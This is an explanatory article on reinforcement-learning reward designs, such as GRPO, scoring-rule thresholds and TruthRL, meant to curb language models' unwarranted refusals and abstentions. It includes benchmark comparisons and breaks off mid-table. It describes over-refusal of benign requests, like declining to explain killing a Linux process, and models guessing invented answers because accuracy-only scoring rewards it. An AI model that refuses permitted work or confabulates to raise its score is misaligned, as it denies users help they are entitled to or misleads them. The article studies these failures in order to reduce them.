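# Reward designs that penalize unwarranted refusal and abstention in language models

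## Refusal, abstention and how reinforcement learning rewards them

Large language models write text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Developers who turn such a model into an assistant usually finish with reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's responses and a training algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. This training affects, among other habits, how often the model declines to give users what they asked for. The same model can decline too often on some requests and too rarely on others.

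Suppose a user asks an assistant how to kill a Linux process, which is routine computer maintenance, and the assistant replies that it cannot help with harming anything. A second user asks the same assistant who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* and gets "I don't know", although it names Jane Austen almost every time someone words the question differently. A third asks who wrote an obscure novel, and the assistant makes up a plausible name.

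The first reply is only slightly exaggerated. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reprints an early chat model's answer to that question, which declined to explain how to harm "Linux processes or any other living being". Lambert attributes such refusals partly to deployment settings, such as the standing instructions a developer places before the conversation, and says they have become less prominent over time.

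### Terms

A refusal is a response that declines a request because the model treats it as harmful or disallowed. It is unwarranted, or an over-refusal, if the model should have fulfilled the request under the policy in force. The same refusal can therefore be correct under one developer's policies and unwarranted under another's. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) separates a content policy, which defines which requests are unsafe, from a behaviour policy, which sets out how the model should handle each kind of request.

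A model abstains, rather than refuses, when it declines because it does not know the answer or because the question cannot be answered from what the user has given. Here, a model knows an answer if it would probably get the question right when it tried. Over-abstention is abstaining on a question whose answer the model knows, as in the *Pride and Prejudice* example above. Confabulation, which most of the literature calls hallucination, is giving a false or invented answer as if it were known.

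Researchers use "refusal" and "abstention" in different ways. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, uses "abstention" for every refusal to answer and sorts the cases by whether the query is flawed, the model lacks the knowledge, or an answer would violate human values. The survey also notes that a model can decline partially. A response such as "I can't answer the question, but I suppose the answer might be..." partly declines and partly answers, and graders often confuse these kinds of response.

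### Why suppressing one failure can raise another

Every response to a factual question is correct, wrong or an abstention, so if training makes a model abstain less often on questions it cannot answer, it will give more wrong answers. Training that encourages abstention can reduce correct answers as well as wrong ones. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) cites a case from HalluLens, a benchmark for confabulation. In one factual task, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, a large open-weight model from Meta, had the lowest rate of false answers among the questions it attempted, but it declined 56.77% of the answerable questions.

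Safety training can also cause unwarranted refusals, because harmless requests can share their wording with harmful ones. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) describes how training a model to refuse more toxic prompts can also make it refuse more prompts that only look toxic.

An audit of 21 open-weight models suggests that this trade-off does not always hold. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) measured how often each model refused benign prompts and how often it produced unsafe content for toxic ones, and found almost no correlation between the two (r = −0.032). On OR-Bench, a set of borderline prompts, Airavata-7B refused 40.70% of the benign prompts and still complied unsafely with 11.70% of the toxic ones, so a high refusal rate is not proof of safety. The corresponding rates for Qwen-2.5-7B were 0.80% and 0.16%. The audit is still compatible with the trade-off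 that *Discern Truth from Falsehood* describes, because comparing finished models from many developers cannot show what happens to one model when its developer pushes for more refusal.

More surprisingly, refusal and abstention affect each other. In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) wrote pairs of prompts that differ in a single phrase, so that the model should decline one and answer the other. They compared the model's internal activity on the two prompts, separately for ambiguous questions, questions beyond the model's knowledge and harmful requests. The three resulting patterns overlap slightly. When the researchers weakened the pattern tied to harmful requests, the model in one case named a fictional actress for a film role that it had failed to recall beforehand. The experiments cover only two small models. *The Unintended Trade-off of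 AI Alignment* (2025) reports interference in the other direction, where improving factual accuracy often weakens refusal, and likewise attributes it to model components that serve both functions.

### How a reward changes a model

In reinforcement learning the model under training is called the policy: given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible response. One training step on one prompt runs as follows. The policy generates a response by sampling from those probabilities. A grader, which may be a simple program or another model, turns the response into a number, the reward. The algorithm then adjusts the model's internal parameters so that the response becomes more or less probable next time. Lambert writes the core of the update as

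$$\Delta\theta \propto \Psi \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

where θ stands for the parameters, s for the prompt and a for the response. The gradient term is the direction in which to move the parameters so that this response becomes more likely. Ψ is a score for how good the response was. A positive Ψ raises the response's probability and a negative one lowers it.

A raw reward makes a noisy Ψ, because a reward of 1 means little on a prompt where every response earns 1. Algorithms therefore compare each reward with a baseline, and the difference is the advantage. Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, gets its baseline cheaply. As introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), it samples a group of G responses to the same prompt, grades them all and computes for each response i

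$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma}$$

Here rᵢ is the reward for response i, r̄ is the group's mean reward and σ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Every word fragment in the response then receives that same advantage.

Suppose the prompt asks what year the Crimean War ended, the group has four responses, and the grader gives 1 for the correct year and 0 for a wrong one.

| Response | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
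|---|---|---|---|
| 1856 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.73 |
| 1854 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 1878 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 1871 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The update makes "1856" more likely and the other three years less likely. If two of the four responses were correct, the advantages would be +1 for the correct responses and −1 for the wrong ones. If all four were correct or all four were wrong, every reward would equal the mean and the model would learn nothing from the group.

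In this formula, a reward for declining matters only relative to the other rewards, because subtracting the mean cancels any constant added to all of them and dividing by the standard deviation cancels any common scale. Scores of +1 and −1 would therefore have produced exactly the advantages in the table. When a grader uses only two scores, the advantages depend on the share of responses earning each score, not on the size of the scores. With three scores, the spacing between them also matters.

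Dividing by the group's standard deviation also amplifies rare outcomes. A single correct response in a group of G gets an advantage of √(G − 1), which is 1.73 for four responses and 7.9 for the 64 that *DeepSeekMath* sampled per question. Lambert describes this as a bias towards questions where nearly all responses get the same result. Some researchers drop the division for that reason, but this weakens the signal from hard questions that the model rarely gets right.

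GRPO can reinforce only responses that the policy samples, so any reward assigned to "I don't know" has no effect if that response never appears in any group.

Most recipes built on human feedback add a KL anchor, which penalizes the trained model for diverging from its starting version. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence takes responses written by the trained model and averages the logarithm of the ratio of their probability under that model to their probability under the starting version. It is zero when the two versions behave identically and grows quickly when training favours text the starting version rarely wrote. PPO, the older algorithm from which GRPO derives, subtracts the penalty from the reward at each word fragment, whereas GRPO puts it directly into the training objective, as *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains, which leaves the advantages unchanged.

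The strength of the penalty for diverging from the starting model depends on its coefficient, which *DeepSeekMath* set at 0.04. If the starting model abstains on 2% of some group of prompts and the trained model abstains on half of them, the divergence for the choice between abstaining and answering alone is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.02) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.98), or about 1.27. The penalty is then roughly 0.05, which is small compared with advantages of around 1. Lambert adds that many recipes for training reasoning models remove this penalty entirely. Without it, no explicit penalty keeps the model near its original rate of declining to answer.

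### Measures

A few ratios describe how a model performs on factual questions. C, W and A are the numbers of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and N is their sum. The table applies the ratios to invented counts for three versions of one model, tested on the same 1,000 answerable questions. The last row uses 200 harmless requests instead.

| Measure | Formula | Starting version | Cautious version | Guessing version |
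|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct / wrong / abstained | C / W / A | 500 / 400 / 100 | 300 / 50 / 650 | 540 / 460 / 0 |
| Accuracy | C/N | 50% | 30% | 54% |
| Error rate | W/N | 40% | 5% | 46% |
| Abstention rate | A/N | 10% | 65% | 0% |
| Coverage | (C + W)/N | 90% | 35% | 100% |
| Precision on answered questions | C/(C + W) | 55.6% | 85.7% | 54% |
| Over-refusal rate | refusals / harmless requests | 5% | 15% | 2% |

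The cautious version gives 200 fewer correct answers than the starting version. At most 50 of those can have become wrong answers, so it abstains on at least 150 questions that the starting version got right. A developer who published only its error rate and precision could still present it as a clear improvement, because it makes an eighth as many errors as the starting version and six in seven of its answers are right. Even a model that answers one easy question correctly and abstains on the other 999 has perfect precision. Scoring on accuracy alone, by contrast, rewards guessing. The guessing version scores best on accuracy because it turned 100 abstentions into 40 correct answers and 60 wrong ones.

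Wen and colleagues conclude that no single measure captures all of this, though they list one meant to, effective reliability, which is (C − W)/N. The starting version scores 10%, the cautious one 25% and the guessing one 8%. That ranking assumes a wrong answer is exactly as bad as a correct one is good, and someone who minds errors less could reasonably prefer the starting version.

Published figures use different denominators. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) counts false answers as a share of all questions, while the HalluLens figure above counts them as a share of attempted answers. The cautious version's confabulation rate is 5% by the first method and 14.3% by the second. The denominator for "abstention rate" also varies. Itai and colleagues compute it only over prompts that the model should decline to answer, so a high value is good.

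Measuring over-refusal requires harmless prompts that sound risky, because factual quiz questions seldom provoke refusals. It also requires a rule for classifying evasive replies. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) counts both direct and indirect refusals, on 962 prompts from OR-Bench and 214 from XSTest, a similar set. Counting only direct refusals would give the same model a lower rate. A model that fulfils every request has an over-refusal rate of zero, so the rate means little without a measure of compliance with harmful requests. Al Hasan and Biswas report both for this reason.

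### Four kinds of prompt

A reward that keeps declining in check has to deal with four situations, each with its own desired response.

| Prompt | Example | Desired response | Failure to avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, answer known to the model | Who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*? | The correct answer | Over-abstention, over-refusal |
| Harmless, answer unknown to the model | Who wrote this obscure novel? | An abstention | Confabulation |
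| Unanswerable as it stands | When did the film *Casino Royale* come out? (More than one film has that title.) | An abstention that names the problem, or a request for the missing detail | An answer to one reading, given as if it were the only one |
| Harmful | Write a tutorial on picking a front-door lock. | A refusal, in the form the policy sets | Compliance |

The last row includes both hard and soft refusals, as distinguished by Mu and colleagues. A hard refusal consists of a short apology and a statement of inability. A soft refusal is for cases such as self-harm, where the response should acknowledge the user's emotional state but still withhold the method. Their policy also identifies borderline requests that the model should fulfil, such as classifying a text about harmful material. These belong in the first row, even if their wording is alarming.

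How a model declines also matters. If it answers a question about an obscure novel with "I can't help with that", it avoids confabulating but leaves the user thinking that the question broke a rule.

The first two rows are hard to reward because their labels depend on what the model knows. Two models can differ in whether they know the answer to a question, and one model's knowledge can change during training, so a list of "unknown" questions drawn up at the start may be wrong by the end. The other labels don't depend on the model in this way. A written policy settles whether a request is harmful, and an annotator can usually see from the wording that a question is ambiguous.

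## How a scoring rule sets the incentive to guess or abstain

A grader can discourage guessing without a list of the questions a particular model can answer. If it scores correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions suitably, a model gets its highest expected score by answering the questions it will probably get right and abstaining on the rest. The minimum probability of being correct that justifies answering depends only on the gaps between those three scores.

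### The answer threshold

Suppose a correct answer earns +1, a wrong answer loses λ points (the error penalty) and an abstention earns s (the abstention score). If the model's best answer has probability p of being correct, answering earns on average

$$p \cdot 1 + (1 - p)(-\lambda) = p(1 + \lambda) - \lambda$$

and abstaining earns s. Answering therefore pays when

$$p > \frac{s + \lambda}{1 + \lambda}$$

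The right-hand side is the answer threshold. It is the distance from the score for a wrong answer, −λ, to the abstention score, divided by the distance from −λ to the score for a correct answer, +1. If the abstention score is halfway between −λ and +1, the threshold is 0.5. The table gives the threshold for several rules and the better choice for a model that has a 60% chance of being right.

| Scoring rule | λ | s | Answer threshold | Average score for answering at 60% | Better choice at 60% |
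|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| Errors cost as much as correct answers earn | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | Answer |
| Errors cost three times as much | 3 | 0 | 0.75 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| Errors cost nine times as much | 9 | 0 | 0.9 | −3.0 | Abstain |
| Abstentions score the same as errors | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | Answer |
| Reward for abstaining, no error penalty | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.6 | Abstain |

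An error penalty does not discourage guessing if abstaining scores the same as a wrong answer, which is why the threshold returns to 0 when λ = 1 and s = −1. If abstaining scores lower than a wrong answer, the threshold is negative, and a model scores higher by inventing an answer it knows is false than by abstaining. If abstaining scores 1 or more, a model gains nothing by answering, even when it is certain.

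Rewarding abstention can have the same effect as penalizing errors. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, an abstention 0.75 and a wrong answer 0. Multiplying each score by four and subtracting three gives 1, 0 and −3, the scores for λ = 3. Such shifts and rescalings cancel out in GRPO, so both versions produce the same advantages in training.

The expected scores for answering and abstaining differ by (1 + λ) times the distance between p and the threshold. When p is close to the threshold, a model therefore loses little by making the wrong choice. Under accuracy-only scoring, a guess with a 2% chance of being right earns 0.02 points on average and abstaining earns nothing, so guessing is better whenever it has any chance of success.

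C. K. Chow derived the rule for pattern-recognition systems in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Such a system can reject an input instead of classifying it, and Chow showed that it should do so when the probability of the most likely class falls below a threshold set by the penalties for errors and rejections.

### One set of results, two rankings

A small penalty for errors can reverse the ranking of two models. OpenAI's blog post *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of the company's older models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The scores below are points per 100 questions, with abstentions scoring 0.

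| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Score at λ = 0 (accuracy) | 22 | 24 |
| Score at λ = 1 | −4 | −51 |
| Score at λ = 3 | −56 | −201 |

o4-mini ranks first on accuracy, although it gives nearly three times as many wrong answers as gpt-5-thinking-mini. The two models tie at an error penalty of about 0.04, and any larger penalty puts gpt-5-thinking-mini ahead. Preferring o4-mini on these results means accepting about 25 extra wrong answers for each extra correct one.

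At λ = 1, however, both models score below zero, so a program that always replied "I don't know" would outscore them.

### Why models guess

The post summarizes *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a preprint by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI and Georgia Tech. They published a revised version in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). They argue that pretraining leaves a model with errors, and that the way the field scores models then gives developers little reason to replace those errors with abstentions.

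Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next word across a large body of text. False statements in that text can cause errors, but Kalai and colleagues show that errors would remain even if every statement in it were true. They show this by comparing the task of writing valid statements with the task of recognizing them.

For the recognition task, imagine a test set in which half the items are valid statements drawn from the training distribution and half are errors picked uniformly at random from all the plausible errors. Any language model can sort this set: call a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors. Each error that passes this cut makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test set, but the model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|, at least twice as much. Adding up the cases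 gives

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here err is the share of the model's own output that is erroneous, err<sub>iiv</sub> is its error rate at sorting valid statements from invalid ones ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), and |V| is the number of plausible valid statements. The last term, δ, measures one kind of miscalibration, the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements above the cut and the total the training distribution gives them. When |V|/|E| and δ are small, a model that cannot tell true statements from false ones must write false ones.

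Birthdays fit these conditions. Each person has one correct birthday and 364 incorrect ones, which makes |V|/|E| small, and no pattern lets a model infer a date it has never seen. Kalai and colleagues derive a more concrete bound for such facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The bound does not imply errors on country capitals, which the text repeats many times, and models rarely get those wrong.

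A model could avoid every error by answering "I don't know" to everything, but it would then be badly calibrated, and pretraining tends to reduce miscalibration. If raising or lowering the probability of all the statements above the cut would improve the model's predictions, training has not reached its optimum, so the miscalibration δ tends to shrink during training. Including abstentions in the training text does not remove the problem, because the proof allows for them.

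The bound applies only to pretrained models. Later training can make a model less calibrated and more truthful, and Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that several techniques already reduce confabulation substantially. They look to benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, to explain why confabulation persists.

Most benchmarks mark each response right or wrong and count an abstention as wrong. Under this accuracy-only scoring, the confidence threshold for answering is 0. Whatever the model believes about the correct answer, some answer has a positive chance of being right, so abstaining is never the best response.

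Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks used in four prominent leaderboards, including MMLU-Pro and GPQA (multiple-choice exams), SWE-bench (software repairs) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level academic questions). Only one, WildBench, gives any credit for admitting uncertainty. In WildBench, a model grades replies to real user requests on a ten-point scale. A reply that does not help the user can get 3 or 4, while a fair reply containing factual errors can get 5 or 6. An "I don't know" could therefore score below a made-up answer, which would make the answer threshold negative.

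The survey covers only the benchmarks featured on the leaderboards as of June 2025. HELM, one of the four leaderboards, also includes a bias test in which "I don't know" is often the correct answer, but this test is on its safety leaderboard, not the one it displays first.

### Stating the penalty in the question

Error penalties solve only part of the problem, because the question alone doesn't indicate whether a wrong answer loses zero points or nine, and no single answering policy is right for both cases. Kalai and colleagues propose "open-rubric" evaluations, which add the scoring rule to the question. For example, a prompt might include the rule that a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, so the model should abstain if its answer is less than 50% likely to be right. With no penalty, the prompt would include an instruction to make a best guess. Existing benchmarks could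 add the rule to their current questions.

They tested the idea with SimpleQA on four models that were at or near the frontier in February 2026, when they ran the queries. They wanted to know which kind of scoring would encourage a developer to adopt a simple method for reducing confabulation, in which the model answers twice and then judges whether its answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer, and otherwise it abstains. The table shows average scores per question, first without this check and then with it.

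| Model | Rule unstated, λ = 0 | Rule unstated, λ = 1 | Rule stated, λ = 0 | Rule stated, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

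The check improves every score when the prompt states the rule. Without the rule in the prompt, it lowers the accuracy of all four models, so a developer who cares about accuracy has a reason to leave the check out.

Part of that contrast comes from the design. At λ = 0 with the rule stated, abstaining is pointless, so the researchers replaced the check with one that selects the better of the two answers, and the gains in that column do not come from abstaining. At λ = 1, the original check helps whether or not the prompt states the rule, so the error penalty alone makes it worth adopting.

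Stating the rule has a clearer effect on the models without any check. At λ = 1, stating it raised Grok 4's score from 0.02 to 0.22 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18. Telling Claude Opus 4.5 to guess raised its accuracy from 0.37 to 0.46, so the ordinary test had understated how much the model could recall. In all but one case the models also abstained more as the stated threshold rose, and none of these changes required retraining.

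Kalai and colleagues also repeated OpenAI's comparison of the two small models, calling the first one GPT-5-mini. Without a stated scoring rule, GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% of the questions correctly, got 20.8% wrong and abstained on the rest, while o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. When the prompt told both models to guess, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose to 21.8%, above o4-mini's 20.2%.

When told to guess, GPT-5-mini answered about an additional 62% of the test, which added 5.8 percentage points of correct answers and 55.9 points of wrong ones. If its other answers stayed the same, it guessed correctly on only about one in eleven of the questions it had previously abstained on. Abstaining on those questions would therefore score better on average than guessing for any error penalty above roughly 0.1.

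### Current models on a test that penalizes errors

AA-Omniscience, a factual benchmark run by the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, penalizes wrong answers, so it does not reward guessing the way accuracy does. Artificial Analysis reported that when the benchmark launched in November 2025, all but three of the models tested were more likely to give a wrong answer than a correct one (*AA-Omniscience*, 2025).

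Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* describes the current version. Its main measure, the net score, adds a point for each correct answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer and gives 0 for abstentions, on a scale from −100 to 100. This is the rule with λ = 1 and a threshold of 0.5. The firm also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and abstentions.

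On this measure, Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. OpenAI's newest models guess much more often. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 17, 2026) gives rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol at maximum effort. GPT-6.2 Astra still came second in accuracy, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

Two models tested slightly earlier show how the choice of rule affects the ranking. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy in that comparison, 68%, and a net score of 46, which imply that it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly and had a hallucination rate of about 69%. Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%, which imply that it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and 5% wrongly. Fable 5.1 ranks above Carbon if the rule deducts less than about half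 a point for each wrong answer, and below it if the rule deducts more.

The hallucination rate would make a poor reward on its own. Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly and 20 wrongly, and abstains on 40. Its rate is 20 wrong answers out of the 60 questions it did not answer correctly, or 33%. If it then learns the answers to 20 of the questions it had declined, its rate rises to 20/40, or 50%, even though it makes no new errors. The net score avoids this problem because each new correct answer adds a point.

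The name "hallucination rate" is also ambiguous, because published figures for the same model are too far apart to be measuring the same thing. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reported that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra gave a rate of 4.2% and then, later the same day, 2%. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) put the model at 51% on the older version of AA-Omniscience.

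Since the survey by Kalai and colleagues, at least one headline ranking has begun to penalize wrong guesses. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives AA-Omniscience accuracy a weight of 10% in the firm's overall index and avoidance of hallucination a weight of 5%. For a model with Gemini 4 Carbon's results, turning abstentions on 1% of the questions into correct answers would raise the index by about 0.087 points, and turning them into wrong answers would lower it by about 0.121. Answering therefore raises the expected index only if the chance of being correct is above the answer threshold of 0.121/(0.121 + 0.087), or about 0.58.

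### Objections

Benchmark scores do not train a model, but Kalai and colleagues argue that developers optimize for them indirectly by using them to choose data, training methods and finished models. Changing how benchmarks are scored could therefore change what models do. That is plausible, but developers can evidently resist the pressure to raise scores. OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini although it was less accurate on SimpleQA than o4-mini, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon rarely guesses.

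The argument is stronger where developers use right-or-wrong grading as the training reward. In the Crimean War example from the previous section, suppose one of the three wrong responses had been "I don't know". It would have earned 0 and received the same advantage of −0.58 as a wrong year. A group with no correct response gives the model nothing to learn from. This training therefore discourages abstention on questions the model sometimes gets right and never encourages it on questions the model always gets wrong. Methods such as TruthRL give abstentions their own score for this reason, though gradient training may not bring a model to the threshold the reward implies.

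Applying the threshold correctly also requires a model to estimate its own chance of being right accurately. With λ = 3, the threshold is 0.75. A model that estimates its chance at 80%, but is right only 60% of the time, will answer and lose an average of 0.6 points per question. A model that estimates its chance at 70%, but would be right 90% of the time, will abstain and miss an average gain of 0.6 points per question.

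In the *Nature* experiment, the models erred mainly towards overconfidence. A model that answered only when its chance of being correct was above the threshold would average at least 0, but at λ = 3 and λ = 9 all four models scored below 0 without the consistency check. Kalai and colleagues count this in favour of open rubrics, because accuracy alone would not have revealed the overconfidence. The negative scores also show that telling a model the threshold is not enough to make it abstain below it.

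A heavy penalty can also make abstaining on every question the highest-scoring policy. The cautious model version in the previous section gave 300 correct answers and 50 wrong ones on 1,000 questions. At λ = 9 it would score −150, while a model that always abstained would score 0. That ranking is reasonable if an error does nine times as much harm as a correct answer does good. If the developer chose 9 just to look strict, the rule ranks a useless model above one that is right in six of every seven answers. Testing each model at several stated penalties guards against this, because a model that always abstains will still score 0 when the prompt tells it to guess. Training with one fixed heavy penalty lacks this safeguard.

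Choosing the penalty is harder than applying it. The Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models, ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. This ranking only requires s to lie between −λ and 1, so it allows any answer threshold between 0 and 1. Kalai and colleagues agree that the right penalty depends on the situation. An invented expansion of an acronym, for example, usually does less harm than an invented weight limit for an elevator.

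Ordinary users rarely state a penalty for wrong answers. A model could learn to abstain when a prompt contains a scoring rule and keep guessing when it does not, and an open-rubric test would not detect this. Kalai and colleagues concede that tests without a stated rule are closer to real use. Such tests could also measure whether a model can judge how serious an error would be without being told, if graders could agree on how serious it is.

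Models could also answer and state how confident they are. Humanity's Last Exam already measures whether stated confidence matches accuracy. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model could get a perfect result on this measure by answering every question wrongly with 0% confidence. Users who ignore the stated confidence would still be misled. But a hedged answer such as "I would guess 1856" can be more useful than silence, and a grader limited to correct, wrong and abstained has no separate score for it.

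## Ternary rewards for correct, abstained and wrong answers

A ternary reward gives abstention its own score. TruthRL, which Wei and colleagues at the University of Virginia and Meta presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. This is the rule with λ = 1 and s = 0, so its answer threshold is 0.5. Several later studies retrain TruthRL for comparison.

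### How TruthRL trains a model

Wei and colleagues trained two open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on CRAG, a collection of factual questions that each come with up to 50 web pages. The training set is small, with 656 questions according to *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which reused it.

The model is prompted to reason step by step and to answer "I don't know" if it is uncertain. The instruction to abstain makes each GRPO group more likely to contain abstentions that can be reinforced. A second language model grades the responses against the reference answer. The KL penalty barely constrains the abstention rate because its coefficient is 0.001, one-fortieth of the value in *DeepSeekMath*.

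For comparison, Wei and colleagues trained the same models with a binary reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for everything else. They tested all versions on CRAG and on three question sets not used in training. NaturalQuestions (NQ) has simple factual questions, while HotpotQA and MuSiQue require combining several facts. In tests with retrieval, the prompt included documents that might contain the answer; without retrieval, the model had to rely on memory.

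### Advantages within a group

If a group of responses to the earlier Crimean War question has one correct answer, one abstention and two wrong answers, TruthRL's rewards are 1, 0, −1 and −1, with a mean of −0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.83. The abstention is 0.25 above the mean, so its advantage is 0.25/0.83, or +0.30. The table also shows the binary reward and two other abstention scores.

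| Response | Binary reward | s = −0.5 | s = 0 (TruthRL) | s = +0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1856 | +1.73 | +1.68 | +1.51 | +1.26 |
| I don't know | −0.58 | −0.15 | +0.30 | +0.70 |
| 1854 | −0.58 | −0.76 | −0.90 | −0.98 |
| 1878 | −0.58 | −0.76 | −0.90 | −0.98 |

Pan and colleagues point out that under TruthRL, a group of G responses with C correct and W wrong answers has a mean reward of (C − W)/G. An abstention scores 0, so its advantage is positive when wrong answers outnumber correct ones and negative when correct ones outnumber wrong ones.

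Wei and colleagues call any group with an abstention and at least one correct answer "anti-abstention", and say that training penalizes abstaining in such groups. The group in the table fits that definition, but its abstention has a positive advantage. Still, they found that abstentions became rarer in such groups during training, perhaps because most of them had more correct answers than wrong ones.

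For any abstention score between −1 and 1, abstaining gets a positive advantage when

$$\frac{C}{C+W} < \frac{1+s}{2}$$

The right-hand side is the answer threshold for λ = 1. GRPO therefore applies the threshold to the share of the group's answers that are correct, which is a noisy estimate of the model's chance of being right. If a model is right 60% of the time, most of the answers will be wrong in about 35% of groups with three answers and one abstention. In those groups, the update favours abstaining, even though answering earns a higher reward on average.

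### Fewer errors, and some lost answers

The table gives correct and wrong answers as percentages of all questions. The model abstained on nearly all the rest.

| Test | Before training | Binary reward | TruthRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, CRAG with retrieval | 48.8 / 43.5 | 60.3 / 39.5 | 56.6 / 19.4 |
| Llama, four-set average with retrieval | 37.7 / 54.1 | 52.2 / 47.7 | 44.4 / 18.8 |
| Qwen, four-set average with retrieval | 38.6 / 46.5 | 47.9 / 50.1 | 37.6 / 14.6 |
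| Llama, four-set average without retrieval | 32.1 / 53.1 | 36.7 / 63.3 | 31.0 / 20.5 |
| Qwen, four-set average without retrieval | 22.7 / 61.4 | 28.6 / 70.6 | 18.6 / 12.9 |

On CRAG with retrieval, TruthRL cut Llama's error rate from 43.5% to 19.4% and also raised its accuracy. The binary reward raised accuracy further but almost eliminated abstention. TruthRL's accuracy was 3.7 points lower than the binary reward's, but its error rate was 20.1 points lower, so it avoided more than five errors for each correct answer lost.

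Without retrieval, training lowered both models' accuracy on all four question sets. Llama's accuracy fell only a little, for example from 40.1% to 38.7% on CRAG. Qwen's fell from 30.6% to 24.9% on CRAG and from 7.9% to 3.6% on MuSiQue, where it abstained on 91% of the questions. Abstaining even more on MuSiQue would have earned Qwen a higher reward, because only 40% of the answers it gave there were right. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama on NQ with the same reward and got a less favourable result, with accuracy on NQ falling from 38.7% to 34.9%.

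Wei and colleagues conclude that TruthRL's models abstain only when they lack the knowledge to answer. They cite results on a set of hard CRAG questions that almost no method answered correctly. TruthRL abstained on 84.5% of them, while the binary-reward version answered nearly all of them wrongly. But the set contains few questions that any of the models could answer, so it is a weak test of whether they abstain when they know the answer.

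Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, reran TruthRL training on three models and three question sets, then compared the trained models' abstentions with the answers each model had given before training. On average, 84.3% of the abstentions replaced wrong answers, so about one in six replaced a correct one.

A filter outside the model did equally well. It sampled ten more answers to each question and withheld the original answer if the ten disagreed too much in meaning. When Zhang and colleagues set it to withhold as many answers as TruthRL did, 84.6% of the withheld answers were wrong. TruthRL still made fewer errors overall, because training had improved its answers. Zhang and colleagues then trained the models for accuracy alone and added a filter based on the models' internal activity. When these models answered the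 same share of questions as TruthRL, the error rate among the answers they gave was on average 1.5 percentage points lower, although TruthRL did better in 10 of the 27 comparisons. Much of what looks like learned abstention may therefore be an improvement in answering.

In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) also had more success with a separate component than with changes to the reinforcement learning. On TriviaQA, replacing a simpler confidence filter with their trained answer selector raised Qwen3-14B's coverage from 20.2% to 30.9% and reduced the share of given answers that were wrong from 23.0% to 14.5%. None of the reinforcement learning changes they tested produced a consistent gain, though each run used only 504 questions.

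TruthRL carried over well to GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Wei and colleagues compared it there with R-Tuning, a supervised method that trains a model to imitate example answers. For each training question, they sampled 256 answers and, if none was correct, used "I don't know" as the example.

| Version, tested on GSM8K | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 83.0% | 16.3% | 0.7% |
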